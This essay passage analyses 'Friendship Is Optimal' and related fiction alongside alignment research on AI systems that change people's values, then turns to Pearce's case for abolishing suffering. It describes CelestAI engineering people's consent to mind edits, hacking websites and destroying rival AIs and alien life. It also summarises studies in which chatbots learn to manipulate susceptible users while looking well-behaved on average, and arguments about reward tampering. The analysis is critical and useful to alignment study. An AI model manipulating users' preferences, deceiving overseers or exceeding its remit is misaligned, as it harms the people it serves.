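His first month as a pony is miserable. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered his brain to make him enjoy being one, and that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. He demands to know why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it did. He asks for the alteration, gets it, and from then on spends most of his time drinking and having sex in a shard with nearly a hundred mares to every stallion.

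Lars was drunk when he agreed to move into the game. A month later, he agreed to let CelestAI change how he felt about his new life. This second change was smaller than it might look, since he still liked drink, sex and himself. CelestAI removed his dislike of being a pony, which was the last thing that kept him from the pleasures he had always wanted. But he had held that dislike firmly for a long time, and he would have defended it if anyone had asked him before he uploaded.

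The month of misery is the cleverest part of the plot. An unhappy resident lowers CelestAI's score, so it had a reason to alter Lars on the first day. The rule about editing minds prevented this, because it requires a real wish as well as the right words. CelestAI could not put the wish into his head directly, but it could put him in a situation that would produce one. In the cold house, this would mean that the helper may not alter the occupant without his consent, so it lets him shiver until he asks. A weaker rule that accepted a drunken yes would have spared Lars the month. The stricter rule still had value because it gave him a chance to refuse while sober, but it also gave CelestAI a reason to make refusing unpleasant.

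### How the Earth empties

Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill and would otherwise die. Another early case is Rachel, a girl who runs away from her abusive mother to an upload centre and becomes a winged filly called Almond Tart. It would be hard to argue that any of these people should have stayed.

Each departure, however, makes staying a little worse for everyone else. People leave the jobs that society needs and nobody enjoys, and those who remain lose the services. A man who would never have left a working town for Equestria may well leave once the town has no doctor or food deliveries, without CelestAI having to threaten him. Eventually nearly everyone uploads, and humanity on Earth dies out within a few decades.

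CelestAI also removes its competition. It destroys an AI that a depressed programmer created by accident and that was about to release an artificial plague, which would have fixed every human face in something like a smile. That AI's goal was as literal as CelestAI's but far cruder. CelestAI then hacks every website it can find that hosts a copy of Hanna's research, deletes the copies, and persuades as many programmers who understand the research as possible to upload. This protects humanity from worse machines, but it also leaves fewer people who could build a better one or work out how to correct CelestAI.

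One man refuses to the end and dies on Earth. Shortly after the last human death, CelestAI begins to take the planet apart and turn it into computers to run Equestria. This timing fits its goal, because a living human presumably values having an Earth to live on. Once no human is left outside Equestria, nothing else on the planet, including animals and forests, counts toward the goal, and the material will satisfy more values as computers.

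CelestAI then sends probes to other stars. It takes in one alien species because the species meets its program's definition of human, though most people would not call it human. It treats species that don't meet the definition, and their planets, as raw material, and consumes galaxy after galaxy.

The Superhappies would never dismantle a species for parts, but CelestAI cares only about those its definition covers. If Hanna had made the definition a little broader, more aliens would have survived, though CelestAI would have wanted to bring them into Equestria too. A forum post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a site for readers of another science fiction setting, calls the story a perfect example of what happens when the makers of a godlike AI get only the tiniest detail wrong. That is a fair description of the error, but not of its consequences. The flaw looks to the uploaded humans like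 an oddly strong enthusiasm for ponies, but it kills the aliens outside the definition.

Hardly anyone in Equestria is likely to learn about the victims. That may help explain why, according to TV Tropes, some readers had to be told that the story was meant as cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. Most of its human characters get what they want, and the victims mostly appear from a distance.

### Síofra wakes up

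Iceman let other writers use the setting, which they call the Optimalverse. Some of them examined things the original covers only briefly, starting with the upload.

The title of Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens* means "heaven is terrifying". Its heroine, Síofra Aisling, is 46, lives in Berlin and hates her job. She uploads in the tenth chapter. Over ten hours, wires thinner than a blood cell grow along the branches of her brain cells and record each synapse. Machines then freeze her empty body, shatter it into powder and bag it for compost.

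CelestAI discards most of the recording, on the grounds that this part is common to all human brains, and replaces it with an improved version of its own design. It keeps what is unique to Síofra, repairs the damage from a lifetime of tiny strokes and knocks on the head, and connects the result to the body of a pony called Lavender Rhapsody.

Some of the changes are repairs. As a child, Síofra rode her bicycle down a flight of stairs, hit her head and lost half her sense of smell. As Lavender, she has it back. Her first meals overwhelm her, though CelestAI tells her that food tasted much like this when she was small. Other changes give her things she never had. She walks perfectly on four legs, and CelestAI explains that she would not have valued learning to walk again like a newborn. When a stallion called Thunder Steed embraces her, his scent makes her heart beat faster, and she doesn't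 know why. CelestAI never asks her about these changes one by one, so her single request to emigrate has to serve as permission for all of them.

Lavender cannot remember giving her consent. Her last clear memory is of walking past the plastic pony outside the centre. CelestAI says that her brain had no time to store the final minutes, but that she stated her wish in a clear, firm voice and was very brave. It also says that it cannot tell her what she was thinking, because it was not yet connected to her mind. Her only evidence that she agreed is the word of CelestAI, which needed her consent.

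At bedtime she asks whether she is still herself. CelestAI asks what her name used to be. She gives her old name, her age and her opinion of her colleagues, and insists that she remembers her life. CelestAI tells her that she has answered her own question, which convinces her.

Lavender gives in rather easily. Whoever woke up in the castle remembers Síofra's past, but she would also remember it if she were a copy, or if CelestAI had altered her character and left her memories alone. Lavender finds it odd that she doesn't mind having every thought read, and she is suddenly ashamed of having made such a fuss about uploading. This might be the natural relief of a frightened woman whose fears came to nothing, or CelestAI might have put it there. Lavender can't tell which, because she would have to use the mind that CelestAI rebuilt.

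### Refusing, and asking for more

Defoloce's *Always Say No* is about the people still on Earth. According to TV Tropes, most of the population has uploaded and civilisation has nearly collapsed. CelestAI recruits Greg, a former American soldier, to reach people who are now willing to follow them. A reader who compared several Optimalverse stories described Greg as a man trying to save lives in a barren world, and said the plot introduces his own reluctance at the start and deals with it by the end.

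The people Greg reaches may badly need rescuing, and CelestAI is offering them safety. But the world is barren because CelestAI's earlier offers succeeded, and everyone he helps brings CelestAI closer to having the planet to itself. He can disapprove of the whole process and still have good reason to help the next person.

In "Friendship Is Optimal", CelestAI needs a person to agree only once and can ask again after every refusal. Suppose that a woman has a 1% chance of agreeing on any given day and CelestAI asks her daily. The chance that she is still refusing after *n* days is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 2.6% after a year and less than one in a thousand after two. Real people are less predictable than this, and someone whose daily chance is zero can refuse forever, as the last man on Earth does in Iceman's story. But nearly everyone else will eventually agree if CelestAI keeps asking.

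*Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (Skyros, 2015) deals with what people might ask for once they are inside the simulation. At the start, Ryan Szilard is worried that Hanna's studio is working on a general AI. By the last chapter he is a winged pony called Mistral, happily married to a mare named Pear Blossom and about to leave on an airship to explore distant lands.

His friend Crystal Seed, by contrast, has asked CelestAI to improve her concentration and working memory, the number of things a mind can hold in view at once. A pony, like a human, can normally hold about seven, but she can hold about seventy. She wanted more, but CelestAI warned her that a bigger working memory makes it easier to invent complicated theories that fit the known facts but are wrong. She has therefore stopped at about seventy until she finds a way round the problem.

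Crystal Seed's permission is as good as any in the Optimalverse, because she knows what she wants and why, and CelestAI volunteers a reason against it. She still fits every word of the goal, since she has friends, who help with her research, and she uses her unicorn's magic in everything she does. Yet she is becoming something that is neither human nor much like a pony, which suggests that the phrase "friendship and ponies" rules out little.

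Her choice also affects Mistral, though nobody had to consult him. When he visits to say goodbye, he can only half follow her conversation. She now talks almost entirely to CelestAI and to minds that have changed as she has, and he could keep her friendship only by changing too. He declines, and realises that they will probably never meet again. One reader saw a similar threat to couples, and suggested that in Equestria the small differences in even a perfect human marriage would drive the partners apart and towards companions made there.

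Mistral has considered asking CelestAI to replace his memories of Earth with a pony's past, but decided that it was probably unnecessary. He used to worry that Equestria was hollow, because even its words, such as "zeppelin", come from a world that its natives have never heard of. He finds it increasingly hard to keep worrying, since living there has made his old life seem empty, and he no longer likes to think about the details. Hanna's rule would have required CelestAI to ask before erasing those memories, but it doesn't require CelestAI to ask before giving him a life so pleasant that he loses interest in them.

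## Granting a wish or changing the wisher

Mistral is content by the time he boards his airship, so by CelestAI's measure he is a success. Ryan Szilard, the worried man he was before he uploaded, might have rated the same life lower. An instruction to satisfy people's values doesn't specify which man's rating should count. Ordinary helpers can often ignore this problem because they have little power to change what people want. For a helper that can edit minds, the instruction has several meanings, some of which require opposite actions.

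### Four ways to keep score

Suppose a woman wants to write a novel. She values finishing it at 10, failing at 0, and a life spent watching sunsets at 2, and she has time for only one pursuit. A helper can support her writing, which gives her a 60% chance of finishing. Or it can edit her brain so that she values the sunsets at 10, and then take her to watch them every evening. The edit always works, and it doesn't change how she values the novel.

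The helper could score its two options by at least four rules:

| Rule | Whose values count | Help with the novel | Edit, then sunsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Hers before the helper acts | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 2 |
| End values | Hers once the helper has finished | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 10 |
| Starting values plus permission | Hers before the helper acts, and no edit without her agreement | 6 | 2, and only if she agrees |
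| Reflection | Those she would hold after thinking it through with full information | Depends on where reflection leads | Depends on where reflection leads |

A helper that goes by her starting values works on the novel, while one that goes by her end values makes the edit. The second helper would make the edit even if she were certain to finish the novel, because the novel would only tie with the sunsets at 10, and the helper could break the tie by setting the sunsets to 11. It chooses that number itself, whereas the novel's score depends on her talent, her health and the number of hours in a day. If the scale has a maximum, the edit can always reach it. The helper also has no reason to choose sunsets over a blank wall, which would be easier to provide.

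Adding a permission requirement to her starting values makes no difference here, because those values already count against the edit, but it does matter when an edit would serve something she already wants. Suppose the helper could remove her dread of criticism and so raise her chance of finishing to 90%. By her starting values, that edit is worth 9, compared with 6 without it. A helper with no permission rule would make the edit overnight. With the rule, it has to ask, and if she would rather keep her dread, it accepts the lower value.

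A helper that goes by end values, as CelestAI in effect does, has a motive to persuade her to permit the sunset edit. The edit is then worth 10 against 6, so the helper gains 4 points if she agrees. Under starting values, the helper would lose 4 points by making the same edit, so it has no motive to persuade her.

The calculation is harder if the helper also considers what the woman would want after reflection. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that, if she thought carefully, she would decide sunsets deserve a 10, and that otherwise her scores would stay the same. The sunsets are then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, which is still less than the novel's 6. They would overtake the novel only if the chance rose above 50%. The best-known proposal of this type is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and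 thought better. The idea is attractive because people do make mistakes about what they want, but the woman might reach one conclusion if she talked to novelists first and another if she talked to monks first, so a helper that chooses the order partly chooses the conclusion.

### Two helpers that mostly change the world

One way to try to avoid this is to forbid the helper to alter anyone's mind, as in Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009). The AI's maker wished for people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, the most important of which was that it should never want to tamper with human minds.

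The story's hero, Stephen Grass, wakes in a stone cell on Mars with the most beautiful woman he has ever met. The AI, in the form of a withered old figure, tells him it has made his body young again and immune to ageing, arranged for him to thrive on cake, and set guards in the air to prevent killing. It has concluded that men and women can never make each other as happy as a purpose-built partner could, so it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created new companions for both. The woman in the cell is one of these companions and is five minutes old. Stephen's wife, Helen, and their daughter are alive and well, but he will not see them for decades.

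This is a catastrophe by Stephen's starting values. When he protests that he doesn't want any of it, the AI replies that it fully understands, can predict every argument he will make, and "was not programmed to care". It expects people to be considerably happier starting in about a week, and Helen to find someone else before Stephen can reach her.

The AI keeps its promise not to edit minds, but Stephen's values will probably change anyway. It has put him with a woman designed to attract him, on a different planet from the woman he promised to be faithful to, and now it only has to wait. A ban on editing minds therefore doesn't prevent values from changing, just as Hanna's rule didn't prevent Lars's from changing.

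One precaution does give the starting values some force, because the AI must shut down if 90% of the human species wants it dead. The share is 89.8% when Stephen asks the AI to die, and the AI vanishes moments later. By then it has rearranged the solar system, and the shutdown comes too late to save his marriage.

A reader of the story proposed a safer wish, that the future should turn out so that the person wishing does not regret it. Another reader answered that the genie would remove the capacity for regret, and a third that killing the wisher would be easier. Both replies assume that the outcome is scored by the wisher's values at the end. But the wish as originally worded specified the wisher at the moment of wishing, informed about every aspect of the future. That is close to the reflection rule and would have ruled out both tricks. The genie would still have had to work out what a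 person informed about everything would regret.

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, people get nearly everything they ask for. Prime Intellect is a computer that runs on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. It has moved humanity into a simulated world where nobody stays dead. It will grant almost any request without asking why, provided that the result affects no one else.

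Caroline, who is 690, hates it. Before the Change, as people call the move, she was 106 and dying of cancer in a nursing home. Prime Intellect made her young without asking. She now competes in staging her own painful deaths, and Prime Intellect always revives her. She keeps fit through real exercise, learns useless skills such as typing, and lives in an empty white space because nothing Prime Intellect could put in it would be hers.

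Caroline's complaint points to a limit on changing the world to suit people, who want to have done some things themselves. If the woman in the worked case values writing a novel at 10 and receiving one with her name on it at 0, a helper that types out a masterpiece has given her nothing. Prime Intellect could stand back, but Caroline would know that it was doing so and that it could end any difficulty at a word. Short of never having existed, it can fully satisfy her only by changing what she wants.

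Lawrence, who made Prime Intellect, managed to forbid it to probe the workings of human minds before it locked him out of its controls. But as he explains late in Williams's book, a person can still tell it to stimulate a particular neuron, and it will, because someone outside it has specified a physical act. Some people search until they find the neurons that give pleasure, have them all stimulated as much as possible, and never do anything again.

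These people asked for each step and have no complaints. Lawrence suspects that Prime Intellect has come to think of a human as something that has desires, asks for them to be satisfied, and then has more. Caroline objects that this is circular, since it defines humans as whatever the machine does things for. Under this definition, a person whose desires Prime Intellect has permanently satisfied stops asking, and so begins to look less like a human and more like someone it has allowed to die.

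The plot depends on this doubt. For each possible action, Prime Intellect divides the harm from acting by the harm from not acting, and it must act when the result falls below one. When Caroline reaches Lawrence's island, the figure for reversing the Change is 4.6. She says she has not considered herself human since the Change, and the figure drops to 3.8. She then argues that pleasure is a black hole that everybody will fall into sooner or later, so the Change will eventually take more lives than it saved. The figure drops to about 1.12, then to 1.002 when Lawrence says he agrees with her. He then asks Prime Intellect to start stimulating his pleasure centre, the figure reaches 0.999, and the simulated world collapses.

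Caroline's argument requires everyone's resistance to fail eventually, yet she has held out for six centuries herself. Still, the novel gives a clear example of people irreversibly rewriting their own lives with a helper that only follows orders. In his essay *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams attributes the trouble to happiness being a state while life is a process. He had known blackjack players so good at counting cards that the game bored them, even with tens of thousands of dollars changing hands every hour. He says AIs could rewire people to be happy in a life that never changes, but he doubts that the result would still be human, "or even alive". The card counters are good evidence that people as they are will tire of guaranteed success, but weak evidence about rewired people, who would be built not to tire of it.

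Williams also suggests an alternative reading, in which Caroline and Lawrence later wake up back in the simulation and the collapse was Prime Intellect's attempt to meet their deeper needs. Caroline would be furious, and he thinks Prime Intellect might then try to make her forget. On that reading, Prime Intellect would start by granting wishes, learn to distrust them, and end by changing the person who made them.

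### Whether it helps to get what one was made to want

Scoring by end values seems wrong to most people who read the sunset case, but the mistake is harder to identify, because after the edit the woman does want to watch sunsets and gets to.

In a purer case from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire itself is not unpleasant. It becomes painful only if you leave it unmet for an hour, and you will always have a supply of the drug. The injection gives no pleasure either. On the view that your life goes better the more desires you fulfil, and the stronger they are, you should accept. If each dose counts for 5 points and finishing a novel counts for 10, forty years of daily doses come to about 73,000 points and far outweigh the novel.

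Parfit expects almost nobody to want the addiction, and he is surely right. He concludes that anyone who measures welfare by desires should look at what people want for their lives as a whole, rather than add up every separate desire. Someone who compares a life with the addiction to a life without it has no reason to choose the first, however many desires it satisfies.

This rules out easy gains from adding desires just to satisfy them, but it only partly settles the novelist's case. Parfit's drug gives no enjoyment, while the sunsets might give a great deal. If the edit merely installed a strong wish to face west at dusk, it would do no more for her than the drug. If it made the evenings a delight, anyone who thinks pleasure is good for people has to admit that she benefits. Asking what she wants for her life as a whole again raises the question of whether to ask her before or after the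 edit, since she prefers the life with the novel beforehand and may sincerely prefer the one on the hill afterwards.

People's wants also change to fit their circumstances without anyone's help. The social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the standard study of this, is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such wants *adaptive preferences*. He distinguishes them from deliberate efforts to shape one's own character, because the fox's mind changes without his awareness. He also offers a way to tell them from learning. Someone who comes to prefer the city after moving there from the country, then prefers the country again after moving back, has only been adapting. A preference for the city that survives the move back is more likely to come from having experienced both.

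Elster's test works tolerably well for the fox but badly for brain edits, because a thorough edit would survive any change of circumstances. The woman could receive a publisher's contract and a free year and still go out to look at the sky. Her love of sunsets would look learned under the test, even though it would be the most artificial desire she had. Elster's other point, that the fox's contempt for grapes is suspect because of where it came from, applies better.

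The philosopher Martha Nussbaum is more concerned with the deprivation that adaptation hides. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes meeting severely malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India. They had not considered themselves malnourished or their water unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise, and then their discontent rose sharply. Judged by satisfaction alone, the programme harmed them. Nussbaum therefore judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy, reading, or leaving home safely, and gives much less weight to what they say they are content with.

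Her approach explains why contentment in bad conditions should worry us, and it would count against the end-value rule wherever an edit makes deprivation comfortable. But somebody has to draw up the list, and a helper that trusted the list over the person could force a contented hermit into company for his own good.

Adaptive preferences are also not always defective. Suppose the novelist has a stroke and can never write again, and over several years she comes to love the evenings on the hill. Her friends would be right to be glad, because she has adjusted to a loss that had already happened. In the original case, the novel still had a six in ten chance when the helper took away her reason to try, so the helper caused the loss as well as her contentment with it.

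It seems that people can really benefit from getting what they were made to want, but only once they want it. After the edit, taking the woman to see the sunset is kind, just as withholding the drug from Parfit's addict at breakfast would be cruel. But the benefit of meeting a want is not a reason to create it. A helper that judges outcomes by the values people end up with misses this distinction, so it can count creating and then meeting a want as solving a problem, even if nobody had one before.

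### The problem in formal terms

AI researchers have run into the same ambiguity, because most training methods assume that people's preferences don't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) starts with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her some. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, since that is easier than getting her to eat vegetables. She would end up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

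In the usual model of such a system, the AI takes an action *a* in a state *s*, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function *R* says how good the step was. The AI tries to make the total as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The same step can earn a different reward for each θ, and the AI's actions can change θ. Over *n* steps the total becomes

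Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ)

and the designer has to decide which θ to put in. Using θ₀, the person's state of mind at the outset, gives the starting-values rule. Using θₙ, the state at the finish, gives the end-values rule. Using some privileged θ* that the designer believes to be correct covers the reflection rule, and Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under that heading. They also consider scoring each step by θₜ, the person's state of mind at that moment, which they call real-time reward.

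Real-time reward lets people judge each moment as they live it, but it can also reward a system for changing their values. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates this at first and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later step at +100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, then showing him the material for *n* steps comes to −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is 0 when *n* is 2 and positive when *n* is greater. A system that looks more than two steps ahead therefore converts him at once.

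Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person would keep giving higher average rewards than the unchanged one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by making the change. Any initial loss of reward happens only once, while the gain recurs at every step afterwards.

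Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, though. A system that optimizes only for the next click will recommend clickbait, which gets the click but makes the user less receptive to everything it recommends later. A system that planned further ahead would predict this harm.

Optimizing for starting values works better for Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and push him back if he recovers by chance. The system can also still change the person's mind. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, and if he becomes one he will hate it. An AI that optimizes for his original ambition coaxes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though becoming a poet changes his values so that he scores every further step at −10.

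The most cautious of the paper's eight objectives lets the AI act only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate the action at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. This works well at first for the novelist. Suppose she has a 30% chance of finishing without help. Her starting self scores doing nothing at 3, help with the novel at 6 and the edit at 2. Her edited self, who still values novels, would score them at 3, 6 and 10. Both selves rate help above doing nothing, but only the edited self rates the edit above doing nothing, so the AI helps with the novel.

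Suppose it could also make her loathe finished novels and score them at −10. That possible version of her gives −3 to doing nothing and −6 to help, so she vetoes the help, even though no one intends to create her. A helper that can change people in more ways must satisfy more of these hypothetical objectors, so one like CelestAI could do almost nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings this rule would allow only inaction. They find that each of the eight objectives either encourages influence that people might not want or is too cautious to be of much use.

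Permission has no direct counterpart among the eight. In this framework, a person's reward function scores states and actions but doesn't separately record what the person thinks about changing from one reward function to another. The woman can give sunsets a 2, but she can't directly say that she would mind being made to love them. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such judgements in future work. Without them, an optimizer following the starting-values rule can change her values if that helps finish the book.

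The examples are deliberately tiny, and they show that a rule can go wrong, not how often it would. The paper connects them to real systems. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers usually train chatbots by having people compare finished answers, so that the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This is closer to end values, because people judge an answer after it has had its effect, and it can reward a model for flattering its judges or hiding things from them.

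Trained systems have acted on such incentives in simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and three colleagues simulated users whose tastes drifted with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-run engagement steered users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. When the researchers penalised it for moving tastes away from the path they would have taken anyway, it largely stopped doing so and still kept users engaged.

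In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a later group led by Marcus Williams, which also included Carroll, trained chatbots to win approval from users simulated by other language models. The chatbots learned to manipulate users, even when only 2% were susceptible. In that case, they learned to identify the susceptible users and behaved properly with the rest, so an average over all the conversations would have looked reassuring. But a chatbot can win someone's approval without changing what they want, and simulated users may be much easier to influence than people. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what such training rewards than about how far anyone's values would shift in practice.

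### Whether CelestAI was the right thing to worry about

In 2023 Iceman said he no longer stood by *Friendship Is Optimal* as a forecast. He argued that large language models work nothing like CelestAI, because they learn human values from their training text and don't have the kind of utility functions that Yudkowsky's theories had led people to expect. CelestAI's horrors come from pursuing one short phrase with perfect consistency, while a system that learned its idea of kindness from millions of books has no such phrase to pursue.

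John David Pressman, who writes about AI, replied in 2025 that the retraction was premature. He accepts much of Iceman's picture. He notes that different models that learn from data about the same world tend to represent it in similar ways, which counts against the old idea that artificial minds would be unfathomably alien. But systems that represent the world similarly can still have different goals. Pressman expects capable agents to join a language model to a planner, which searches for the sequences of actions that score best. The language model may be kind, but the harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to find actions that score well because of some accident in how its goal was written down, and to override that kindness.

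Pressman adds that the easiest way to get a high score is often to seize whatever records the score. People mostly resist a similar temptation: heroin would feel wonderful, but they don't plan to get it because they have learned in advance to fear what it would make them want. In the terms of the worked case, they judge the addict's satisfaction by their starting values. Pressman would like AI agents to learn a similar aversion from many small tasks on which cheating spoils the larger plan. He estimates about an 80% chance that general-purpose agents will avoid this trap, partly because the problem appears so early that developers can't build useful agents without dealing with it.

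His argument is about machines tampering with their own rewards, but it also applies to the stories. When the score is a person's satisfaction, the person is what records it. Editing the novelist to love sunsets is therefore the same shortcut as seizing the counter, and a planner that searched hard enough would find it for the same reason.

Iceman's point about learning values from text is a good answer to the fear that an AI would never understand what people care about. CelestAI never had that problem because it could read an uploaded mind completely. Carroll and colleagues also assume a system that knows exactly what a person wants in every state of mind and how each action would change that state, yet they still find no rule that works everywhere. A language model might understand why the woman wants to write her novel and how happy she would be on the hill without it, but its designers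 would still have to decide which of those facts it should act on.

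## Whether a life without pain would be worse

A helper could follow the best possible rule about whose values count and still aim at a poor sort of life. The Superhappies aim at a life without suffering. Someone who objects to how they impose it on humans might still think they are right about pain, and that humans ought to get rid of it themselves.

The Superhappies' offer to end human pain covers several kinds of suffering that work in different ways. Bodily pain usually warns of damage to the body. Grief depends on believing that someone has been lost. A woman grieving for her husband stops at once when she hears that he survived the shipwreck, whereas a burn keeps hurting after a doctor says it is harmless. Embarrassment depends on how people think they look to others. Frustrated desire is wanting something and not having it, and it may hardly hurt at all, as when someone would like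 to see Japan one day. The Superhappies have a frustrated desire themselves, since they want to end human pain and have not yet done so.

A reason to keep one of these unpleasant feelings may not be a reason to keep the others. In each case, people might need the feeling itself or only its function, which something else could serve.

### Pearce's case for abolishing suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that humanity should use biotechnology to end suffering in people and animals. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, a 2024 blog post about his followers, he thinks ending poverty and disease would not be enough, because people get used to better circumstances and drift back towards their usual mood. The brain circuits behind misery evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes spread, which is no reason for anyone to want them now. The drug selegiline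 relieved Pearce's own severe depression, but he hopes for a genetic change that children would inherit.

Pearce wants to make every feeling better while keeping the differences between them, rather than have everyone feel the same bliss all the time. Suppose human feelings run from −50, for despair, to +50, for ecstasy. Pearce would move the whole range up by 100, so that the worst moments felt as good as the best do today. Holding a hot pan might go from −40 to 60, and letting go of it from 10 to 110. Letting go would still feel 50 points better, so a cook would have as much reason to do it as before. A wirehead who felt 150 either way would have no such reason. Degrees of pleasure could therefore motivate people to avoid harm, as pain does now.

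Yudkowsky considers the same idea in *Serious Stories*, an essay he posted in January 2009, three weeks before he began *Three Worlds Collide*. He points out that adding a trillion to the utility of every outcome changes nothing for an ideal optimizer. For such an optimizer, Pearce's plan would preserve every choice but also achieve nothing. The plan could help people only because they are not ideal optimizers, and their brains produce good and bad feelings through different circuits. We therefore can't conclude from the arithmetic that a drop from 110 to 60 would make a real cook let go as fast as a drop from 10 to −40 does.

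Even in theory, raising the value of every day by the same amount could change whether someone wants to go on living. A dying man who expects ten more days at −20 each faces a total of −200, and if death counts as zero, he would rather die sooner. If each day is raised by 100, the total is +800, and he would rather live all ten days. Pearce would presumably welcome this, but it means that his plan would change what people think about staying alive, as well as how they feel.

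He says that ending suffering is compatible with most moral theories, provided they don't require *involuntary* suffering to continue. Unlike the Superhappies' offer, this position allows for adults who want to keep their pain.

### People who cannot feel pain

The most obvious objection to Pearce is that pain protects the body. Some people are born unable to feel it, and many of them injure themselves badly.

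*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) begins with a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died at about fourteen after jumping off the roof of a house, before the researchers could examine him. They then studied six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. The children could feel touch, warmth and pressure, and the adults around them considered their intelligence normal. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in their first four years, and two had lost the last third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until they limped or stopped using a limb. The children felt no pain because of a mutation that disables a channel pain-sensing nerves use to fire.

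Mutations in another gene, PRDM12, have similar effects. In *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, three of the five patients had lost the tip of the tongue, and three had broken limbs.

The largest set of cases involves a condition in which people also cannot sweat. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) added three patients to 178 from earlier reports. Of the 181, 75% had injured themselves, for example by biting, 64% had fractures or deformed joints, and 24% had recurrent or severe infections. But 75% had an intellectual disability, which could account for some of the injuries. The effect of painlessness is easier to see in a girl of normal intelligence who twisted her ankle at seven. She felt nothing and walked on it for a week before going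 to hospital because of the swelling. Doctors found a fracture, and she later needed several operations.

Early deaths are harder to interpret. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) reports that nearly 20% of children with this condition used to die before the age of three. These children also can't sweat and can overheat fatally, so painlessness was not the only danger. Survival has since improved considerably through earlier diagnosis and vigilant care, which provides part of the protection that pain normally would.

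All these patients lack the warning that pain gives as well as the unpleasant feeling. Their injuries are strong evidence against simply switching pain off, which Pearce does not propose, but much weaker evidence against replacing it.

### Whether a warning has to hurt

Few people have tried to build a replacement for pain. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* (Rodríguez-Blanque, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a single device, designed in 2019, that alerts people to extreme temperatures.

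The surgeon Paul Brand tried to make a substitute for pain for leprosy patients, whose disease destroys the nerves that carry it. He describes the project in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey. His team put pressure sensors in gloves and connected them to a buzzer. Patients who wanted to finish a job ignored the buzzing, and warning lights worked no better. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, but some patients switched the system off before doing anything likely to trigger it. Brand concluded that the signal had to hurt and had to be beyond the patient's control.

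In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern explains why a signal as crude as pain might be useful by comparing it to bankruptcy, which limits how long a company can follow a clever plan that isn't working. Pain likewise soon stops a person from walking on a broken leg, however good their argument for doing so.

Brand's patients show that people override a warning if they can, but not that pain is the only warning they would obey. The patients had ordinary minds and an added buzzer, whereas the Superhappies redesign the mind. Yudkowsky guesses that a redesigned mind could have an urge to avoid damage without the intolerable feeling. The reflex that pulls a hand off a hot pan before the person feels the burn already works somewhat like this. But a broken leg needs weeks of rest, and an urge strong enough to keep an impatient runner in bed might be unpleasant to resist, though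 only people who resisted it would suffer.

A great deal of pain protects nobody. A woman in labour or a man dying of cancer gains nothing from a warning at full strength. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that up to half of British adults have chronic pain, and that it moderately or severely disables about 12% of them, or up to 6% of all adults. The protective argument gives them no reason to keep it. In *From Pain to Suffering*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reserves the word "suffering" for the state in which pain is so strong and persistent that the wish to escape it pushes aside every other goal. A person in that state is less able to look after a damaged body or anything else.

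### Jo Cameron

Admirers of Pearce often point to Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who seems to have little pain or distress and to live well. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. After a thumb operation at 66 that normally hurts a great deal, she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. After a hip replacement the year before, she had rated it 0 every time except once, when she said 1. She feels a pleasant glow when she eats Scotch bonnet chillies. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

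She still connects with other people. Astral Codex Ten describes her as a patient, kind special education teacher who has married twice, gets on well with her two children, goes to political protests and cries at sad films.

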